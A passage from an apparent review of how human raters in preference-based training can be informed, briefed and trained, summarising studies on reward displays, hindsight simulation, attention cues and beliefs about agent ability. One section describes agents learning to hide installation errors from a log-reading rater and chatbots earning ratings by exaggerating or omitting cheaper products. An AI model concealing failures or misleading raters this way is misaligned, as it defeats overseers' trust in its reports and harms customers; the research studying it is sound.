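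When the displayed numbers are correct, a rater who overrules them lowers conformity to the preference model. But if the numbers are estimates, an answer that merely follows them gives the learner no new information, and only raters who use their own judgement can correct the learner.

It is hard to say how many raters would defer to the number shown. About three quarters of the answers in the display experiment agreed with it, but many of those raters would have given the same answer without seeing it.

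Research on other kinds of labelling suggests that people vary in how readily they correct the labels they are shown. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed AI-generated labels. Those with more negative attitudes towards AI and automation corrected the labels more often. They also changed more labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer mistakes. More than half of the annotators did not answer the attitude survey, so this result covers only those who did. Offering extra pay to the best performers made no meaningful difference.

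If people treat reward estimates similarly, the raters who trust AI most will correct those estimates least, and bonuses won't solve the problem. Bonuses would also be hard to award, because a developer trying to learn people's preferences has no correct answers to check the raters' answers against.

A developer could ask raters to answer before showing them the estimate. This would stop the estimate from influencing the label, but also from helping raters follow the target model. The developer could instead hide the estimates on a random share of the pairs and compare the answers. In the coin example, raters who didn't see the estimates would mostly answer "B", so the developer could tell that the displayed estimates caused the "A" answers. The comparison would work only if those raters could judge a segment's regret without the estimates, for example because they had learned to estimate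 it themselves.

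## Showing raters consequences and pointing them to what matters

A developer who doesn't know the reward function can still show raters facts about a behaviour, such as what happened after the clip ended or which errors were missing from the log. The developer can also point raters to a feature of the behaviour, such as how close a robot came to a person. Neither requires the calculations that make it impractical to show raters return and regret.

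Facts and emphasis affect raters differently. Suppose that a rater scores a behaviour by adding up its features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_l \beta_l \, w_l \, b_l$$

Here $w_l$ is how much the rater values feature $l$, $b_l$ is how much of it they believe the behaviour contains, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention they pay to it. Giving the rater a fact corrects $b_l$ and emphasising a feature changes $\beta_l$, but neither should change $w_l$. The formula combines a model of raters' beliefs from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) with a model of attention from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026).

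For example, a robot carrying a mug might tilt it where the camera can't see. A second camera angle would correct the rater's belief about the tilt. Asking the rater to watch for tilting would change how much weight they give it, even if they had already noticed it.

### What the rater cannot see

Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

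*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a learner concludes from such feedback. In the paper's model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. The learner assumes the rater saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each behaviour *looks* to the rater, and training then pushes the agent to look good.

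In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, while a successful one still appears. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the agent's reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$.

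Suppose that $r = 1$ and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log entry for CUDA | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | none | 1 | −2 |
| tried CUDA, failed and hid the error | none | −5 | −2 |
| tried CUDA, failed and left the error | error | −4 | −4 |
| tried CUDA and succeeded | success | 11 | 11 |

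The rater prefers a missing entry to an error, so the agent learns to hide errors. If the installation works half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for leaving them in the log. The true averages are 3 and 3.5.

A rater's suspicion keeps the agent from learning to hide errors only if it is strong enough. When CUDA is worth attempting, the agent learns to hide errors if the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, this threshold is about 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that something failed when the log shows no errors still rewards the agent for hiding the failure.

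Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of value to prove that it did well. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who doubts that no message means success teaches the agent to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent trained this way shows at least one of the two problems whenever its policy is not optimal.

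The obvious remedy is to show the rater the suppressed errors. The estimates in the table would then equal the true returns, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding a failure. The developer wouldn't need to know how much the rater thinks a failure lowers the return. But raters must be able to absorb what they see, and a real log can run to thousands of lines.

The alternative is to leave the rater's view limited and account for it in the preference model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where the standard learner had chosen a worse policy. A learner that knew the rater's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The rater's answers therefore can't show how they value the two separately, however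 many of these logs they compare. Showing the rater a fuller log will help.

Lang and Forré extend this approach by attributing feedback to the behaviour the rater believed they saw. Praise for the robot hand would then count as praise for grasping the ball. They prove that this recovers the rater's values if the rater's beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. The work is theoretical and requires a good model of what raters believe. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead have a second language model read an agent's full record and report deception, and they penalise the agent when a verifier confirms the report.

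### Letting raters see the outcome first

Sometimes raters lack a relevant fact because they can't yet see the outcome. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by recommending a better television or by describing a bad one as good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate feedback rewards both.

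People find it hard to discount bad advice until they learn the truth. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants never learned the correct answers. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in four previous rounds persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right in all four.

Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, moves the rating to after the outcome:

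1. A customer tells the chatbot what they require and asks about three products. The chatbot knows the products' features, but the customer does not.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a world model predicts what happens next, for instance whether the television has the required resolution. The developer can keep the conversation out of its prompt, so that the chatbot's claims don't affect the prediction.
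4. The rater sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and chooses between the service at two shops.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't change the predicted outcome of a purchase by exaggerating. But if the world model overrates a product, the chatbot can still earn good ratings by steering customers towards it.

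Hindsight also brings people's answers closer to the partial-return model's predictions, because showing the outcome in effect lengthens the clip. In the coin example, segment A has a partial return of −1 and segment B has −3, so the model favours A. If both vehicles then drive to the goal by the best route, the totals are 43 for A and 45 for B, and the same model favours B.

Liang and colleagues give a bound on what the rater still misses. If each step's reward counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the unseen steps can change the difference between two totals by at most

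$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 when the rater sees no outcome and about 0.05 after 50 steps.

A single outcome also depends partly on luck, as in the earlier gamble. Hindsight labels based on one outcome therefore suit a learner that assumes change in expected return better than one that assumes regret. Simulating many outcomes reduces this problem because good and bad luck average out.

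### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues used a language model playing the customer to produce their training labels. They measured the result by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,807 for a suitable television when the cheapest one costs $1,475 scores 0.82.

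With immediate feedback, a chatbot based on the Llama-2-7B language model achieved an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its utility was −0.71, meaning its customers would have been better off leaving the shop. With feedback given after an outcome simulated by a much larger model, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, so the method didn't depend on a very accurate simulation.

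The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
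| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that outcomes change people's judgments, because the same people gave both ratings. But these participants were testing finished chatbots and did not supply the training labels. Part of the evidence for using simulated customers as a substitute comes from a separate check with ten scenarios. In all ten, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people.

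Raters can still be misled if they see only some of the outcomes. In the main version of the method, buyers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer got the racks they wanted and had no reason to complain, so this partial view of the outcome rewarded the chatbot for leaving things out.

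### Evidence without a verdict

A display meant to give raters facts can easily include an AI system's opinion too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared displays with and without such opinions. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. Some raters saw only search results and selected quotations, while others also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

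Raters relied too much on the fuller displays. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. This held even on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On those sentences, the AI was 60.5% accurate and the majority vote of unaided raters was 71.3% accurate. When people with evidence judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

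As raters gained practice, evidence stopped helping them, and some of the more leading displays made them less accurate. A separate experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also suggests that showing answers is riskier than showing evidence. Seeing an AI model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

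Over-reliance on AI judgments would be much harder to notice with preferences, because there are no correct answers to check them against. So a developer who wants raters to know that an installation failed should show them the error message, without any AI judgment about which agent did better.

### Pointing to a neglected feature

Emphasis can help raters who see everything but can't attend to all of it. Merker and colleagues study robot arms that first learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching an arm to carry coffee may always keep the mug upright but vary how far it passes from a laptop.

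The robot can't tell from this whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it. In the formula at the start of this section, $\beta_l$ and $w_l$ appear only as a product, so indifference ($w_l = 0$) and inattention ($\beta_l = 0$) produce the same evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduced a method that looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. A language model helps filter out features that don't matter for the task. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations.

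*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons, which take less physical effort. It uses the list of neglected features in two ways:

- The **informed prior** is the robot's starting estimate of the weights. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-demonstrated features, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and sets those of irrelevant features close to zero. The program then selects the pairs of paths from which it expects to learn most, which tend to differ in the neglected features.
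- The **explanation** tells the rater which feature the robot is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it when comparing the paths. The learner then interprets the answer as if the rater had ignored everything else.

The explanation therefore asks people to behave as the learner's preference model assumes. Suppose a rater gives a weight of 3 to keeping the mug upright and 1 to staying away from the laptop. Path A stays 2 units farther from the laptop than path B but tilts the mug by 1 unit more. If the rater weighs both features, A's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1 and they choose it with probability 0.27. If they attend only to the laptop, the advantage is 2 and the probability rises to 0.88, from which the learner can recover the correct laptop weight of 1.

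If a rater still gives the mug half their usual attention, A's advantage is only 0.5 and they choose it with probability 0.62. The learner assumes that the rater ignored the mug, so it would estimate the laptop's weight at 0.25. One participant in the user study said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, so this kind of mismatch is plausible.

The simulations measured how well the paths ranked highest by the learned reward function scored under the true one. On this measure, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one scene with two neglected features.

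These gains came from the prior, without explanations. Explanations were less successful in simulation. With one neglected feature, the versions that used them did well at first and then declined. Adding explanations to the standard method made it worse in the long run, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh the neglected feature against the others.

The simulation was also a hard test for explanations. The simulated raters already gave every feature full attention without them, so an explanation could only make them ignore something. Real people may overlook features, and emphasizing those features could help them notice what they missed.

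Merker and colleagues tested this in a user study with 12 people. Each person used all four combinations of prior (informed or standard) and explanations (with or without). The researchers told participants the four goals of the coffee task and showed them three good paths. In each condition, participants answered ten comparisons with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten with distance from a person as the neglected feature.

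The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward functions. Explanations helped more when the robot used the informed prior (interaction *p* = 0.002), probably because asking someone to focus on the laptop is useful only if the two paths pass it at different distances, and the informed prior makes such pairs more common.

Participants found comparisons with explanations easier and less demanding, but they didn't feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn. They had no clear favourite among the four conditions. The robot received the correct neglected feature every time, so the study can't show what happens when an explanation points people to the wrong one.

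### When a fact is also emphasis

The robot's explanations directed participants' attention and revealed something about the learner, but they added no facts about the paths, which participants could already see. Hindsight simulation and the fuller installation log do add facts, but showing people facts can also change what they attend to. Liang and colleagues' buyers learned whether a product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. This corrected their beliefs about the requirement and may also have led them to give it more weight relative to price.

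A developer could separate the two effects by showing one group of raters a fact on its own and another group the same fact in a plain list with everything else they might care about. If both groups had been told the other facts beforehand, a difference in their answers would probably come from the fact's prominence. Otherwise, it could also come from the other facts in the list. The developer would then have to ask whether raters gave the prominent fact more weight because they value something they had overlooked, or only because the display drew their attention to it.

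## Telling raters about the agent they are training

A fuller log or a second camera angle corrects what raters believe about the agent's behaviour, but raters can also be wrong about the agent itself. Suppose one clip shows a car turning onto a short road along the edge of a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is best for a perfect driver but disastrous for a poor one. Even a rater who sees both turns clearly and knows what every outcome is worth has to decide how well the car drives to choose between the clips.

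In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters use their beliefs about the agent's capabilities to settle such questions, and that a preference model should include those beliefs.

### Putting the rater's belief into the model

The regret model scores each action by its optimal advantage, which assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on. The belief-based model uses the advantage under the policy that the rater imagines the agent following. If we call that policy $B$, then

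$$A^B(s,a) = Q^B(s,a) - V^B(s)$$

$$P_B(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^B - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^B\Big)$$

Here $Q^B(s,a)$ is the return the rater expects if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as the rater imagines it will, and $V^B(s)$ is the return the rater expects from state $s$ before seeing the action. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, this model becomes the regret model.

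In the cliff example, suppose the agent loses 1 point per move, earns 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for going over the edge. The clips show only the turn. After it, the cliff road takes four moves, each with some chance of a fall, and the inland road takes eight safe ones.

| Chance of a fall per move, as the rater sees it | Value of the cliff turn | Value of the inland turn | Probability of preferring the cliff turn |
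|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 41 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 41.2 | 41 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 37.4 | 41 | 0.03 |

Two raters with the same reward function can therefore give opposite answers, almost with certainty, because they disagree by two percentage points about the driver.

If the learner assumes that raters imagine a perfect driver, it will misinterpret the cautious rater's preference. The inland road is 4 points worse for a perfect driver, so the learner must infer that something about the cliff road itself is bad. This mistake may do no harm while the car drives poorly. But if a developer later uses the same reward function to train a better driver, that car will avoid the cliff road too.

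Dandekar and colleagues also give a simpler example, a choice between a safe option and a risky one that pays off only if the agent acts well afterwards. Say that the safe option is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. If the rater thinks that the agent wins with probability $p$, the risky option is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. At $p = 0.6$ the risky option is worth 2, and the rater chooses it with probability 0.88. At $p = 0.4$ it is worth −2, and the rater chooses it with probability 0.12.

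Here, unlike in the earlier gamble, the agent's later actions decide the outcome, so a perfect agent always wins and the regret model always predicts a preference for the risky option.

### When the belief matters

The rater's belief matters most when a clip stops before the outcome is settled. Suppose that every action has exactly one possible result and that the agent fails only by choosing badly. The intermediate values then cancel, as they did for regret, and the sum of advantages over a segment is

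$$\sum_\sigma A^B = \Sigma_\sigma r + V^B(s_{\text{end}}) - V^B(s_{\text{start}})$$

If both clips start in the same state, the last term is the same for both. If both also run until the task ends, $V^B(s_{\text{end}})$ is 0, and only the rewards in the clips remain. A rater who watches the car drive the whole cliff road safely should prefer it to the inland drive, by 45 points to 41, even if they think the car was lucky to survive.

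Longer clips are therefore an alternative to telling raters about the agent. The learner can infer the rewards from finished drives, including some that end in a fall, and the car can learn during training how often it falls. Longer clips aren't practical for tasks that would take raters hours to watch. The same reasoning suggests that raters' beliefs about the agent matter less when they compare two complete chatbot answers than when they judge an unfinished chain of reasoning or one turn of a long conversation.

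### Which belief produces the best agent

An inaccurate belief does harm only if it changes which action looks best. If the agent in the risky example wins 60% of the time, a rater who thinks it always wins will still favour the right option. If the agent wins only 30% of the time, the same rater will teach it to take a risk worth −4 points on average instead of the option worth 0. A rater can also be too pessimistic. If they put the chance of winning at 40% when it is really 80%, the agent learns to turn down a risk worth 6 points on average.

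Dandekar and colleagues prove a general bound on the error of the learned policy, which depends on the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and an idealised set of beliefs. A standard argument from reinforcement learning shows why a bound of this kind is possible. Suppose the rater's estimate of each action's value is never wrong by more than $\delta$, where the true value takes the agent's limits into account. The action that looks best may be worth $\delta$ less than it seems, and the best alternative may be worth $\delta$ more, so a single decision loses at most $2\delta$. If each step's reward counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the total loss is at most

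$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This simple version assumes that the labels follow the belief-based model, that there are enough of them for the learner to recover the rater's values exactly, and that the agent then always attempts the action with the highest value. The bound also covers the worst case, so it can be very loose. For example, a rater who believes the agent wins 60% of the time when it really wins 40% overestimates the risky option by 4 points. The bound for that decision is 8 points, but the actual loss is 2.

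Dandekar and colleagues also ran synthetic experiments in which they chose the simulated rater's belief about the agent's ability and saw what the agent learned. Having the rater assume an optimal agent was often a mistake, but the belief that matched the agent's real ability wasn't always best either. In a grid world with a noise level of 0.1, a mismatched belief produced a better policy than the matching one.

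One possible explanation is that exaggerated beliefs can make labels more consistent. If an agent wins the risky option 55% of the time, a rater who knows this sees an advantage of only 1 point and chooses correctly with probability 0.73. A rater who thinks the agent wins 90% of the time sees an advantage of 8 points and almost always chooses correctly. With few labels, the second rater's may be more useful. A developer can't easily exploit this, because an exaggeration that helps with one decision can make the rater prefer the wrong option in another.

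### Whether people's beliefs affect their answers

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters fit the belief-based model or judge a turn by the turn alone. They primed people about what a driving agent could do, then asked them to judge videos of the car. The priming changed people's beliefs about the agent, and those beliefs had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. Simple interventions were enough to change the beliefs, so raters don't seem to hold fixed views about what an unfamiliar agent can do.

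In the terms used earlier for features, priming might change people's attention as well as their belief. Someone who has just thought about a car crashing may give more weight to safety in general, whatever they believe about this driver. Choices between finished drives that start in the same place could help tell the two effects apart. Under the model, beliefs about the agent shouldn't affect these choices, so if priming does, it has done more than inform people about the driver.

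Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about the agent's limits and show them its current behaviour between rounds of labelling.

The second practice is useful because training changes the agent. Suppose the agent succeeds at the risky option 30% of the time at first and 80% later, and raters know its current success rate. They will choose the risky option with probability 0.02 early on and almost 1 later. A learner that pools equal numbers of early and late labels will estimate that the two options are about equally good, which is wrong for both versions of the agent. Developers who update raters' beliefs should therefore record which version each label refers to, and give old labels less weight or drop them.

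Showing raters the agent's current behaviour also leaves open whether they should judge for the agent as it is now or as it will be after training. If raters favour routes that keep a clumsy car off the cliff road, it may never get the practice it needs to drive there safely. Showing them a forecast of how the agent will drive after training would avoid this, but a forecast can be wrong and is harder to check than a clip of what the agent does today.

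### Knowing that one's choices train an AI

Telling raters about the agent also reminds them that their answers will train it, which can change their choices even if they learn nothing about its abilities. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis studied this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

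The first two experiments appear in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told participants in one group that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The control group heard nothing about training.

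In the first experiment, the training group (110 people) rejected more unfair offers than the control group (103 people; *p* = 0.01), but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The training group could have been rejecting unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later, so the second experiment added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI.

| Comparison with the control group | People in the training group | Approximate difference in acceptance of unfair offers |
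|---|---|---|
| First experiment, AI they would meet | 110 | 0.36 standard deviations lower |
| Second experiment, AI they would meet | 127 | 0.62 standard deviations lower |
| Second experiment, AI only others would meet | 107 | 0.69 standard deviations lower |

These differences are moderate, as calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. The two training groups in the second experiment didn't differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.69), which makes self-interest an unlikely explanation. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, probably because of the $4 offers. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

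These rejections cost little. Participants received 5% of what they had earned in one random round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen. Someone who rejected all twelve unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink if teaching the AI cost participants more.

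*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the effect across five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people (WashU, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*). In one version, participants rejected more unfair offers even after hearing that nobody in the study would meet the AI (WashU TRIADS, *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*).

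The change in behaviour also lasted. The researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept to their new behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. Raters may therefore not go back to their old way of answering when a briefing ends, so a developer who wants to compare answers with and without a briefing should use separate groups.

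*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments, in which the AI instead learned how to *respond* to proposals that the participants or others would make in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants money both in the current round and later, once the AI had learned to accept low offers. Participants rejected them anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. But someone who cares more about fairness than about a few cents could also reject those offers after careful thought.

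In all the 2023 comparisons, only the training groups saw the webcam icon. People may act more fairly when something reminds them of being watched, so the icon could explain part of the effect. An ultimatum game also differs from a preference comparison, since players decide about their own money and raters usually have no stake in either clip.

Even so, the experiments point to a problem that the belief-based model doesn't cover. In that model, raters report which segment is better for the agent they imagine, but a rater who is trying to teach may choose an answer for its effect on the agent. For instance, a rater who finds the car too reckless might pick the more timid of two clips, even when it is the worse one, hoping to make the car more cautious. The learner would take this as a sincere judgment that the timid clip is better.

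### What a neutral briefing would contain

Raters need some picture of the agent to judge an unfinished clip, so they will form one even if they are told nothing about it. They may get it from films, other AI products or the first few clips they see, and different raters will form different pictures. The participants in the 2023 experiments knew that an AI would learn from them but not how, so they had to guess that too. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt to whatever learning method they were told about, and might punish unfair offers more if the AI were trying to maximise its own reward.

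For the car on the cliff road, a neutral briefing might read: "The current version of this car has driven the cliff road 200 times and gone over the edge 14 times. Here are ten of those drives, picked at random. We expect the finished version to drive about as well. The car will learn to do more of what you choose. Please choose the turn you think is better for this car, and don't try to make up for mistakes you have seen in other clips."

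The briefing gives a failure rate because words such as "unreliable" mean different things to different people, and one or two percentage points can matter a lot, as the table above shows. The drives have to be a random sample, since ten crashes or ten perfect drives would mislead raters even if every clip were genuine. Raters learn from the forecast which version to judge for, and from the last two sentences how the car will use their answers. The briefing leaves out which road is better, because raters have to weigh the risk against the longer drive themselves.

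A developer can check whether the briefing worked by asking raters how often they think the car would fall and comparing their estimates with the measured rate. The developer should also ask a group that received no briefing, to find out what raters assume by default. Developers would need a separate justification for asking raters not to make up for earlier mistakes, because that request tells raters how to answer rather than what the car can do.

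## Teaching raters to compute return or regret

A briefing about the agent gives raters facts, but training can also teach them a rule for choosing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to work out a segment's return or regret in their heads, so the screen didn't need to show any numbers during the real comparisons. The software therefore no longer has to know the reward function that the learner is meant to infer, which was the main obstacle to the display method.

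### The lesson

The researchers called partial return the "score so far" and taught regret through three quantities, one at a time: the score so far, the "biggest possible score increase" (the most the van could still earn from where the segment ended) and the "biggest possible final score" (the sum of the first two). The raters never had to learn the terms "partial return" and "regret".

Suppose two vans start in the same cell, six moves from the destination on ordinary road. Van A moves to a neighbouring cell that has a coin but is farther from the destination, goes back to the starting cell, then returns to the coin. Van B drives three cells straight towards the destination.

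| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −1 | −3 |
| Biggest possible score increase | 44 | 48 |
| Biggest possible final score | 43 | 45 |

A rater who follows partial return should choose A, and one who follows regret should choose B.

The biggest possible final score differs from regret because it leaves out the best score available from the start. Omitting that score simplifies the lesson and does no harm when both segments start in the same cell, as they did here. With different starting cells, it could mislead raters in the same way as the "best possible score given your moves" in the display experiment. The shortcut also requires a task without randomness, because otherwise it measures change in expected return.

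Training and testing went as follows:

1. Raters drove the van while the screen showed the quantities they were learning. The partial-return group then calculated the score so far for three segments. The regret group calculated the biggest possible score increase for three segments and the biggest possible final score for three. Both groups received feedback.
2. They compared six pairs of segments without guidance.
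3. The researchers told them to choose the path with the higher statistic and took them through a detailed example.
4. They compared six more pairs. After each answer, right or wrong, they saw an explanation of why one path was better.
5. They learned how *not* to choose. The instructions told the partial-return group to ignore how well the van might do later, and told the regret group not to go by the score so far alone.
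6. They compared another six pairs with feedback.
7. They drove on the test map and then compared 50 pairs from it, without feedback.

Both groups practised on the same pairs, which came from other maps. The two rules give different answers for some of these pairs, so a rater who used the wrong rule would be corrected. The control group learned what "score so far" meant but skipped the calculations, the rule and the practice comparisons.

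The test question also differed between groups. The partial-return group was asked which path had the highest score so far, and the regret group was asked which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the lesson and the wording. Even a rater who had forgotten the lesson would have seen the right statistic named in the question for every pair.

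Two more groups could have separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of the question. One would take the lesson and then answer the neutral question. The other would skip the lesson and answer the question about the score so far, which even the control group knew enough to understand.

### How closely trained raters followed the rule

With ten raters in each group, the noiseless partial-return model matched 75.5% of the answers from raters taught to compute partial return, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The noiseless regret model matched 75.4% of the answers from raters taught to compute regret, compared with 68.8% in the control group. The cross-entropy loss under the target model also fell in both cases.

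The evidence is much stronger for partial return than for regret. If two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, the gain of 21.8 percentage points for partial return is almost four times its standard error. The gain of 6.6 points for regret is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to which ten people ended up in each group. This calculation is rough and probably a little pessimistic, because it ignores that all the groups compared the same pairs.

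Trained raters matched the target models about as often as raters who were shown the numbers, at 75.3% and 75.8% in the display experiment. The researchers chose the pairs differently in the two experiments, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

The researchers checked whether raters who did better on the last six practice pairs also followed the rule more closely in the test. If so, a developer might be able to use practice scores to identify raters who need more training. In the partial-return group, everyone had the same practice score, so the researchers could not compute a correlation. In the regret group, the correlation was −0.14 (*p* = 0.71). Ten people and six pairs are too few to rule out a useful relationship, but the result doesn't support using such a short quiz to screen raters.

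### The same rule in a new task

Ideally, raters would train once, on a toy task with known rewards, and then judge the task that matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a version of this with ten new raters per group. The trained raters took the same lesson with the delivery van, learned the rules of a second grid world and immediately compared segments from it. The control group learned both tasks but wasn't taught a rule for choosing between segments.

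In the second task, a spaceship earns 50 points for reaching Earth and loses 100 if the flight ends in failure. It loses 5 points for any other move in open space and 15 for any other move in an asteroid field. A gold nugget adds 3 points and a piece of space junk subtracts 1.

If two spaceships copied the vans in the table, with a nugget in place of the coin, their scores so far would be −9 and −15, and their highest possible final scores would be 11 and 25. Each rule gives the same winner as before, but raters have to redo the calculations. For partial return, they add up three new numbers. For regret, they also have to find the best route from where each ship stopped and decide whether to fly around the asteroids.

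| Rule taught | Control group's match with the rule | Trained group's match with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Partial-return training clearly carried over. The gain of 26.3 points is about five times its standard error, under the same assumption as before. The researchers report *p* = 0.049 for this comparison, but such a large gap with nearly 500 labels per group should give a far smaller value, so the reported one must be a mistake or come from a different calculation. Regret training made no visible difference.

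Even the success with partial return falls short of what a developer needs. The raters learned a new set of rewards, but they learned them as numbers, and the procedure otherwise followed the first experiment, in which the statistic was named in the question. Someone judging a real robot or chatbot has no such numbers and would have to decide how much a scratched table or a rude reply counts before adding anything up.

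### Why regret training may not have carried over

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two tasks and a demanding calculation wore raters out. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing, with an average rating of 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. It also rated its own skill at working out the statistic lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither appeared in the experiment with only one task.

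This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and people can feel less skilled at a harder calculation without being tired. If fatigue was the problem, it should have got worse during the test. Each rater saw the pairs in random order, so anyone with a record of that order could check this by comparing the first 25 answers with the last 25.

The researchers' other explanation is that the control group already followed regret fairly closely. In the first experiment, raters' answers agreed with regret only 75.4% of the time after training. If that is near the limit of what people can do by planning routes in their heads, training could add only two or three points to the control group's 72.9%, and an experiment of this size couldn't detect so small a gain. But more than a quarter of the control group's answers still disagreed with regret,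 so a lesson that made people better at planning routes should have been able to increase agreement.

The sample may also have been too small to detect an effect. With the same correlation of 0.05, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about ±10 points, so a gain as large as the 6.6 points in the delivery task would fall well within it. The experiment gives no evidence that regret training carries over, and only weak evidence that it doesn't.

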